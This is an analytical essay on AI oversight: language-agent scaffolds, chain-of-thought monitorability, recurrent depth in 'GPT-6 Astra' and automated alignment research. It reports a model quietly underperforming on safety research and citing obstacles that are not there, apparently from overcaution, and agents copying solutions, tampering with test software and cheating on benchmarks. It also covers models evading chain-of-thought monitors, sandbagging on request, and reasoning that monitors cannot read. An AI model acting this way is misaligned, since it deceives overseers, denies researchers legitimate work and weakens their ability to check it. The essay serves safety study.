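*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, develops a similar argument in more detail. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are agents built on a language model. Each agent has a text file that holds its backstory, its goals and everything it has observed. The model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for each day. One agent woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading its neighbours. Anyone who opens the file can read what the agent is trying to do.

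Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design eases three problems. First, rewards often fail to capture what people want. Researchers once rewarded an agent for the height of the underside of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it learned to flip the brick over. With a language agent, they could have written the instruction in English and relied on the model's common sense. Second, agents can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is sound. An agent trained where keys were scarce and chests were common went on collecting keys when it no longer needed them. A language agent that knows what keys are for should stop when it has enough. Third, nobody can read a neural network's reasons directly. The network inside a language agent is still opaque, but people can read the agent's plans in the file.

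They then revised Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that people lose control of AGI with catastrophic results. Each row in the table assumes that AGI exists and that the claims in the rows above it are true.

| Claim | Carlsmith's estimate | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than similar unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet situations that make them seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
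| This permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini present the reductions as illustrations, and they mean the final figures to allow for the chance that developers build something other than language agents. If other kinds of AGI kept the original risk of 10%, an overall risk of 0.05% would require a chance of more than 99% that AGI takes the form of language agents, even if those agents were perfectly safe. An overall risk of 1.9% would require a chance of at least 81%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected language agents to win because they were more capable and easier to use, but acknowledged that developers would invest in reinforcement learning if it produced better agents.

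A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked whether an agent whose beliefs and goals are all in text could compete at strategy with people, who also draw on knowledge they have never written down. The commenter also asked about attacks on the underlying model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did consider whether this model might develop its own goals. They thought it would struggle to pursue them, because nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, and anything it stored for later use would be visible in the agent's text file.

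The philosopher Inchul Yum objected that agents that are easier to align are also easier to misuse. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini replied that Yum had counted harms, such as wider surveillance, that better AI would make possible even without language agents. Yum had also left catastrophes from misaligned AI off his list of harms, although preventing them is the main reason for using language agents. This reply shows a gap in Yum's argument, but it doesn't show that the extra misuse would be small.

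### Habryka's prediction

Habryka, commenting on Christiano's argument, doubted that agents would stay like this. He expected the fastest route to better agents to be end-to-end training, in which developers put a model in complicated environments and reward it for completing whole tasks. The model then learns its own way of dividing up the work instead of following steps that people designed. Habryka thought this was among the worst ways for AI to develop if people wanted to align it.

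Habryka also doubted that elaborate scaffolds helped much. He knew of no natural task on which splitting the work among sub-processes worked better than a good prompt, until someone pointed out Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Its creators had removed parts of its scaffold one at a time and found that those parts mattered. Habryka accepted the example but guessed that a company like OpenAI would get the same result with a lot of reinforcement learning and a little scaffolding. Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference, probably smaller than the difference RLHF makes.

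Habryka's prediction has held up better. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company trains its models to reason privately before they reply or use a tool, to keep that reasoning as they work, and to continue from a summary when the record grows too long. Its products run the models the same way. The large-scale reinforcement learning behind the 2026 incidents also rewarded agents for the results of long tasks.

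The scaffolds are often simple. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes OpenAI's Codex as a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Anthropic's Claude Code is also a loop, but the model can start helper agents whenever it chooses. METR's Triframe is closer to the 2023 design. Before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions and further copies rate the proposals.

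This undermines Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's answer about hidden goals, because a model trained as an agent doesn't need to be told that its outputs control one. When a commenter brought up such training, Kirk-Giannini replied that the result would not be a language agent in their sense, and that showing that other designs are dangerous does not refute a claim about theirs. That is fair, but it makes the argument much less relevant to the agents that companies sell.

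Christiano had suggested a compromise in which developers train agents on an overseer's opinion of each action, without rewarding the action's consequences. He thought this would be about as safe as training a model to imitate people and more likely to be competitive, though perhaps still not competitive enough. OpenAI's newer graders partly follow this approach by assessing the way a model did a task, but they also reward success.

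### How much of the performance comes from the scaffold

METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own general-purpose scaffolds by estimating two models' time horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code did better than METR's simplest scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamples. For GPT-5, Codex did better than METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR's wrappers for the two commercial products were still rough, and people tend to use these products interactively, whereas METR's tests involve no human help.

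Developers' self-reported coding results show the scaffold mattering less over time. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected these results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and part of that smaller gap may come from combining two models. One of the simplest scaffolds scored 76.8%. Changing the model still made a large difference. A different scaffold, SWE-agent with added tools, scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Opus 4.

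Yao and colleagues also found that the scores of models with higher averages tended to depend less on the scaffold. On the 274 tasks that involved only text and data, the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models. It was 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that worked badly with two of the seven scaffolds. Even strong models varied more in how often they completed every part of a task. For GLM-5.3, that rate differed by 13.5 percentage points between scaffolds.

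Other studies attribute much more to the scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard that tests models with several scaffolds, and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did. In extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They also cite a 2023 estimate that some improvements made after training, including scaffolds, had the same effect as increasing training compute 10 to 100 times. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that, on the same leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of coding problems with a scaffold made for such work and 34% with a general one.

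The two kinds of finding are compatible because an unsuitable scaffold can halve a good model's score, while scores from well-made scaffolds often differ by a few points. The general scaffold made models take every action by writing Python code, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that their results depend on using it as the baseline.

A share of variation is also easy to misread as a share of capability. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines the harness share as

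(SS_H + SS_MH) / SS_T.

SS_T is the total variation in scores, measured as a sum of squared differences from the average. SS_H is the part due to some scaffolds being better overall, and SS_MH is the part due to some scaffolds suiting particular models. The table applies these measures to invented scores.

| Models compared (all numbers invented) | Scores with scaffold A | Scores with scaffold B | Harness share |
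|---|---|---|---|
| One strong, one weak | 70 and 50 | 68 and 30 | 19% |
| Two strong | 70 and 69 | 68 and 64 | 70% |

In the second comparison, the scaffold changes scores by only 2 and 5 points, compared with 2 and 20 in the first, but it accounts for a larger share of the variation because the models are so similar. In a study of closely matched models, scaffolds can therefore explain most of the variation even if training supplied nearly all of the ability.

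In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the model's score on unfamiliar puzzle games, which come without instructions, depended heavily on its scaffold. In September 2026, Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses features OpenAI designed for its models. The gap was widest at the low reasoning setting, where the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

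The better scaffold kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised long records, whereas the standard scaffold kept only the notes the model wrote. Neither change divided the games into steps or supplied a strategy. OpenAI had already found that the same two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Without them, the model had to work out each game afresh at every move. In both cases, the scaffold made a large difference by preserving the reasoning of a model that had trained with such a memory, so the results don't support the idea that human-designed steps supply the ability.

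### Groups of agents and what passes between them

A scaffold can also run many copies of a model at once. If the copies communicate in ordinary language, investigators can reconstruct what the group did, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face. But a person spending one minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files in that case would have needed about 29 working weeks, so investigators have to leave most of the reading to another model.

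Readable messages can still be hard to follow. In its notes on the puzzle games, Astra developed a shorthand with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which lists changes to two coloured mechanisms. Someone who knows the game can work out what this means, but a monitor that sees only the notes might not.

ARC Prize could not see any of the private reasoning in the higher-scoring runs. OpenAI describes it as a series of messages, so the company may be able to read it. The loss of access would be more serious if agents exchanged their networks' internal representations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes before it writes a word. These could carry more information than text, and agents wouldn't have to write it out. An investigator with a complete record of the exchange would be unable to read it. ARC Prize's results don't show that any system does this. But on the games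 Astra solved with both scaffolds, it needed 49% fewer tokens (words or parts of words) in the higher-scoring runs, so developers already have a financial reason to prefer memory that outsiders can't inspect.

### Which of the four reasons still hold

People can still judge many of an agent's steps, but this hasn't prevented reward hacking as hoped, because developers now train agents on results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied published solutions from the internet on 351 of the coding tasks it solved. When the team blocked the site it copied from, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. A person reading the record would recognise the copying as cheating, so readable steps are useful for catching misbehaviour, but they did not make the model less inclined to cheat.

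The argument that weaker models would be enough has little support in practice. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the company's scaffold raised Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%, which would put it level with Astra. But this is a vendor's account of its own product, and memory matters unusually much on this benchmark. In the coding results, no scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet came within 19 points of the lowest score for Opus 4. Developers also have no reason to stop at the weaker model, since they can put the same scaffold around the stronger one. Christiano's claim may still be true of two equally capable systems, but scaffolding has not kept the models themselves small.

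Readable communication is still an advantage wherever developers preserve it, though it has the same limits as any chain of thought. Readers can also miss what an agent leaves out. In a policy-review task that Yao and colleagues set, 64 of 70 combinations of model and scaffold got the main rulings right, but 21 failed to cite an exception that applied to one case. The records looked sound unless someone compared them with the original policy.

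The opportunity to intervene has held up best, because it depends on the software around the model rather than on how the model learned to act. With internet access, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 attempts, and in 25 of those it downloaded the project it was supposed to repair. Dan and colleagues took two measures, neither of which required reading the model's reasoning. They first changed the scaffold so that agents could connect only to the model itself. Some agents then tampered with software stored on their own machine, in ways that did not show up in the code they submitted, so the team moved each agent's code to a clean machine before testing it. The tampered software was therefore not used in the tests.

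## Recurrent depth and the loss of readable reasoning in 2026

Safeguards that work without reading a model's reasoning became more important in September 2026, when reporters learned that OpenAI had built part of GPT-6 Astra with a technique called recurrent depth. The technique lets a model do more work before it writes each word. It can make models considerably cheaper to run, according to Fortune (2026), but safety experts fear it will make people lose the ability to monitor how AI agents reason sooner. Developers gained both capability and oversight from chain of thought, but with recurrent depth they may gain capability or efficiency and lose oversight.

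### Running the same layers again

An ordinary transformer runs its layers once for each token. A network with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times. For example, a hypothetical 60-layer network might run its middle 40 layers four times.

1. The first ten layers turn the text so far into an internal representation.
2. The middle 40 layers work on this representation and produce a revised version.
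3. The network feeds the revised version back into the same 40 layers, and does this three times.
4. The last ten layers use the result to choose the next token. The network adds the token to the text and starts again.

The network stores only 60 layers, but information passes through the equivalent of 180 before the network produces each token. If each round of the earlier arithmetic puzzle takes ten layers, the ordinary network can do six rounds before it has to write something down, and the looped one can do 18. Real networks don't divide their work so neatly, but the extra passes allow more steps that depend on one another.

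Looping doesn't save computation by itself. If the ordinary network needs 1,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem, it runs 60,000 layers, while a looped network that wrote the same amount would run 180,000. But if the extra silent work cut the reasoning to 250 tokens, the looped network would run only 45,000 layers, a quarter fewer than the ordinary one. The whole saving would come from omitting text that a monitor could have read.

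Loops can also save money without shortening the model's written reasoning. A 60-layer network that runs twice does about as much computation per token as a 120-layer network but needs only about half the memory to store its layers. Redwood Research also cites a 2025 design by Geiping and colleagues that can vary how much computation it does for each token, so it could do less for easy ones. How much loops weaken oversight therefore depends on how a developer uses them.

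### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to measure how much hidden reasoning a model's design allows. They define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through something people can read, such as a written token.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure a network's depth by breaking it down into simple operations on one or two numbers and counting the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Counting layers would be a poor measure because designs differ in what a layer contains. Operations done in parallel don't add to the depth. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the results, and adding 1,024 numbers takes ten.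 A tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output has a depth of nine: two steps for the first layer, four for the second and three for the output.

The largest version of Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, has a calculated depth of at most 11,662 steps. The true depth could be lower, since there may be a shorter way to compute the same thing. Only 340 of the steps depend on the length of the text, so longer documents add very little depth.

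Redwood Research gives a rough formula for a standard transformer:

layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ length + 17).

Width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, and length is the number of tokens in the text. With a width of 8,192 and a length of 131,072, each layer adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps. In a looped model, a layer adds these steps each time it runs. The table applies the formula to invented models of this width and length.

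| Model | Layers between readable outputs | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 60 layers | 60 | 5,160 |
| Standard, 120 layers | 120 | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, all run twice | 120 | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, middle 40 run four times | 180 | 15,480 |
| 60 layers, middle 40 run 16 times | 660 | 56,760 |
| 60 layers, 1,000 reasoning steps without writing | 60,000 | 5,160,000 |

According to Redwood, no open-source chain-of-thought model has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown little in recent years. A looped model can stay within this range, but a developer can also go far beyond it by adding passes. Even doubling the depth would equal years of growth under the older designs.

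The last row of the table represents latent reasoning, in which a model can feed its internal state back into itself for many steps instead of writing a token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes OpenAI's change as letting models think for longer before each token of the chain of thought. That is much less extreme because the model still writes a readable token after each set of loops.

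Depth is useful because a developer can calculate it before training a model. But it measures what a design permits, and a trained model may use less. Calculating it also requires deciding what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, or whether training pushed the text towards human language. Redwood counts text as readable if the model originally learned to write it from material people can understand, even if later training has made it illegible. A low depth by Redwood's definition therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning.

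### What OpenAI reported about Astra

According to Gizmodo, The Information reported the use of recurrent depth on 1 September 2026, less than a week after METR and Redwood published their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra and acknowledged in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI used largely the same tests as in its 2025 study of monitorability. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning. This was mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, but it remained in tests of destructive actions and in health questions where the patient had expressed an opinion. In these cases, the added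 information changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently.

A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of this was a real improvement, since Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. Some of it came from Astra being worse at hiding a prohibited task that testers had told it to do. A monitor with access to everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

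Since much of the loss came from brevity, OpenAI might recover some of it by having Astra write more. That would be another monitorability tax, and it would use up some of the savings that make recurrent depth attractive. It might also fail if the extra text had little to do with the model's answer.

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, also measured two abilities that could make monitoring less reliable. No-CoT capability is what a model can do without writing a chain of thought (CoT). CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. A model with high controllability may also be able to keep incriminating reasoning out of the text.

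| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability, reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability (UK AISI) | Not given | 48% | 93% |
| No-CoT time horizon in mathematics (UK AISI) | Not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The controllability figures are the share of chains of thought that followed the instruction. OpenAI compares reasoning of similar length because longer text is harder to control. UK AISI also found that control weakened considerably over longer stretches.

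The time horizon is a 50% horizon like METR's, but for competition problems that the model must answer immediately. Astra's horizon is more than eight times Sol's. UK AISI warns that the estimate may be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems or their solutions in training.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a different set of tasks and gives some support for a large increase. It estimates a horizon between eight minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, which makes the limit of its ability hard to measure. The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and colleagues, had projected 25 minutes by 2030, a level Astra may have reached about four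 years early.

Neither ability shows that Astra evades monitors in ordinary use, which UK AISI did not test. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to, including by deliberately doing badly on a test. However, it found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside text about something else. A task that needs a lot of written reasoning should therefore still leave evidence, but Astra can do more without any. UK AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, though it was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more phrases with no clear meaning.

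### Better behaviour that is harder to check

OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol. It reran 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs, compared with 73 of Sol's. By this measure, Astra behaved better than Sol, even though its behaviour was harder to check.

The two are hard to separate, because the evidence of good behaviour comes partly from monitors. Astra's reasoning also mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of these runs, and Sol's did in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it recognised the test, although the check could catch only suspicions that appeared in the text.

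Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes how OpenAI's researchers later noticed that Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported nonexistent obstacles when they gave it safety research. They then tested it on matched coding tasks, and it completed about 10% of a hidden checklist when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capability research. In most of the original sessions, Astra's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Sol did not show the same behaviour.

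Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically. He thought it might find the tasks suspicious but prefer not to refuse openly. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, called the finding terrifying if true and asked the company to investigate further.

Given the medical experiments of Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, one would expect this kind of failure, because doing slightly worse takes little planning. It also matters for weighing capability against safety, because a model that quietly does worse on safety research gives capability researchers a relative advantage.

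### Whether the architecture is to blame

OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes are not the main reason for the model's greater controllability, and fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training. It was still investigating the cause, but found that controllability rose together with the model's capability without a chain of thought and, unlike in previous models, increased especially during reinforcement learning.

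Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI is less able to rely on the chain of thought, none of them architectural. First, models now reason while they communicate with people, use tools and work with other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Second, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Third, stronger pretraining has made them more capable even when they don't write out their reasoning.

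Others doubt that this is the full explanation. Redwood considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being a significant factor. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that OpenAI did not consider changes in its training data, which may now include many examples of AI companies monitoring chains of thought. A model could learn from these examples what monitors look for. The same post interprets OpenAI as saying that recurrent depth caused neither change, but the system card rules out architecture only as the cause of the change in controllability. The card makes no such claim about no-CoT capability, which extra passes through the layers would be most likely to improve.

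The controllability rate had already risen from 1.7% to 16.1% between GPT-5.5 and Sol, which gives OpenAI some support. If recurrent depth was new in Astra, it can't explain that rise. The no-CoT results fit the architectural explanation better. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra did much better on tasks that require a series of dependent steps, an improvement that greater depth should make possible. However, a larger or better-trained network might also improve on these tasks. A clean test would train two models that differ only in whether they have loops and compare them at equal capability.

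### OpenAI's November study

On 10 November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect no-CoT capability and controllability. It found that the two have different causes.

Models reasoned better without a written chain of thought (no-CoT) when the base model, the network before reinforcement learning, had lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of eight, it is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The finding supports Pachocki's claim that better pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. But some architectural changes also improved no-CoT reasoning, so general progress in intelligence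 explains only part of the improvement. The finding does not show how much recurrent depth contributed to Astra's results.

Reinforcement learning and model-generated data, by contrast, could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability but conclude that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. This is more pessimistic than blaming the architecture alone, because a developer can remove loops from its next model but can hardly give up better pretraining without losing much of the capability it wants.

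The result for reinforcement learning differs from what OpenAI had reported in March in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The 13 models in that study followed instructions about their chains of thought between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control declined when models reasoned for longer or had more training after pretraining. In one model, control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning.

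That model was small and openly available, with seven billion parameters, and was trained on mathematics. Astra's training covers far more kinds of work, much of which involves following instructions and communicating with others, and this might teach a model to control its text in general. The length of the reasoning may also have contributed. Reinforcement learning often makes models write longer chains of thought, which are harder to control, so a model could appear to lose control simply because it writes more. Either explanation would make the March result true of the model OpenAI tested but a poor guide to larger ones. OpenAI said at the time that it did not know why controllability was low or whether it would stay low.

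### When less text does not mean worse monitoring

Silent reasoning may sometimes be readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that researchers may be able to translate some internal states back into words with the logit lens, which shows what token a network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. They therefore leave open whether latent reasoning should count as unreadable. Pachocki wants to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a network's internals. If such tools work well enough, a looped model could become easier to monitor than one would expect from its written text.

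According to Inc. Russia's summary of the November study, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some of the tests. A model may be able to write in alternating capitals without being able to judge which details would alert a monitor.

More text can even make a monitor miss more violations. In a UK AISI simulation described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra monitored its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, for violations. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or explain the result. Models from the same family may share blind spots, so a monitor may accept a justification that it would have written itself. OpenAI had temporarily asked UK AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's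 models, which the institute says made its evaluations less effective. Anthropic had found a similar problem when one of its newer monitors accepted Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

These results weaken the assumption that losing readable reasoning always reduces safety, but they don't show that the general trend is harmless. In OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to the reasoning usually did much better than those with access only to actions. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. Monitors with access to both GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

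### The precedent

According to Tech Brew, Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, warned that the shift to recurrent depth could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". His warning makes more sense as a claim about where the technique could lead than about the harm Astra has done. Once a model contains loops, its developer can keep adding passes, and competitors that want to match the developer's prices have a reason to do the same. Pachocki himself has warned against a race into unmonitorability, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), and he co-wrote the 2025 position paper that urged developers to track monitorability.

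Like OpenAI, the developer of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, has changed its design. Redwood finds that a recurrent component gives Kimi K3 significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers have, and calls this somewhat concerning. OpenAI's choice made less difference if rivals would have adopted such designs anyway, and more if they were holding back because they expected others to hold back too.

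Under the general test described earlier, a technique that makes equally capable systems harder to oversee, as recurrent depth does, has a negative safety gain. It can pass only if speeding up AI is itself beneficial, which requires the time recovered later to be worth more than the time lost now. Christiano's central guesses made the two equal. The test leaves out the ordinary benefits of cheaper models, and Pachocki would add that defenders need powerful AI soon. But those benefits would have to be large enough to justify the loss of oversight, and a developer that gains revenue from the savings is poorly placed to judge that alone.

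The dispute also reached OpenAI's staff. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Understanding AI, they appear to have been raising concerns about the Hugging Face attack and keeping AI systems legible. Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting and which she had asked it to remove. OpenAI says its investigation confirmed that all three had mishandled sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The 2025 position paper lists Korbak and Balesni as its first two authors,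 and Korbak also worked on both the March and November studies.

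## What a month of extra time is worth, and when

A technique that speeds up AI leaves less time to prepare now but may give some of that time back later. Christiano's central guess in 2023 was that a day later on would be worth two days now, and his conclusion about agents depended on that number. He had little evidence for it, but research from the second half of 2026 provides some evidence both for and against it.

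An extra month could become more valuable as dangerous systems get closer, because researchers will have realistic systems to study, more people will work on safety, governments will respond to what AI can visibly do, and AI itself will do some of the safety research. It could also become less valuable, because competition may leave developers no room to use the time well, automated research may shorten the whole period to a few months, and researchers can't finish ten years of work with one year left.

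### New faults and old ones

The covert underperformance that OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra is a good argument for taking extra time later in development. According to the OpenAI account that Zvi quotes, the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed about as much of a task whether OpenAI framed it as safety or capability research. Researchers therefore could not have studied the problem in that model, however much extra time they had.

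They can study many other faults in much weaker models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study from August, tested whether AI agents could find ways to train such faults out. It covered ten, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

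For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

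A model that went from 40% to 55% would score 0.25. The agents aimed to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen.

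The study also paid 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts and so includes some luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage and a researcher $150, and agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

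In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 and raised that model's alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. This result is encouraging for plans in which each generation of models helps align the next, but the score covers only the ten faults and comes from the same kind of audit that the agent was trying to do well on.

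A developer could run thousands of such searches in an extra month, so on this evidence a month with capable AI looks far more productive than a month without it. But if agents can find a good fix in two days, having six months instead of three matters little for this kind of work. The extra month helps mainly with work that agents can't speed up. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when a model works on a task for days, so each test of a fix would need many long runs. They worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

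### Research that nobody can easily check

The agents had benchmarks that showed whether a fix worked, but much alignment research has none. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a programme in which AI systems and people together align each successor. Even if no system sabotages the work, the results could look convincing but contain critical errors that both people and agents miss. The developer would then be confident in a successor that was not aligned. If that happened often, an extra month of automated research would increase the developer's confidence more than it improved safety.

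Even with benchmarks, 39 of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues examined involved cheating. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

AI also has to help safety research at least as much as capability research, or the later period benefits capability more. OpenAI's test of Astra is the most direct measurement of this so far. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that OpenAI kept the technical content of the code the same in both versions of a task and changed only the names, comments and documentation. If the resulting ratio of 10% to 16% held for research in general, Christiano's guess of two would fall to about one and a quarter. A single coding test can't establish that, and a share of completed items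 is not a research speed, but the result is unfavourable to safety research.

The cause seems to be excessive caution. The gap shrank to less than one point when OpenAI excluded every attempt in which Astra's reasoning contained even brief ethical doubt, and it grew by half when Astra was instructed to be careful. It was close to zero early in reinforcement learning and widened as training went on. OpenAI could eliminate it by subtracting the changes one dataset had made to the network, though it has not established that the dataset was the cause. OpenAI can probably fix the fault. Until it does, Astra is a worse assistant for safety researchers than its score on ordinary coding tasks suggests. One project at OpenAI was stuck for days until the researcher switched to another model.

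### The acceleration at Anthropic

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the best outside evidence of how much automated research has already shortened the period. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

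| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The last two rows come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of METR's own doubts, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that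 METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify much of this. A later METR post about publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

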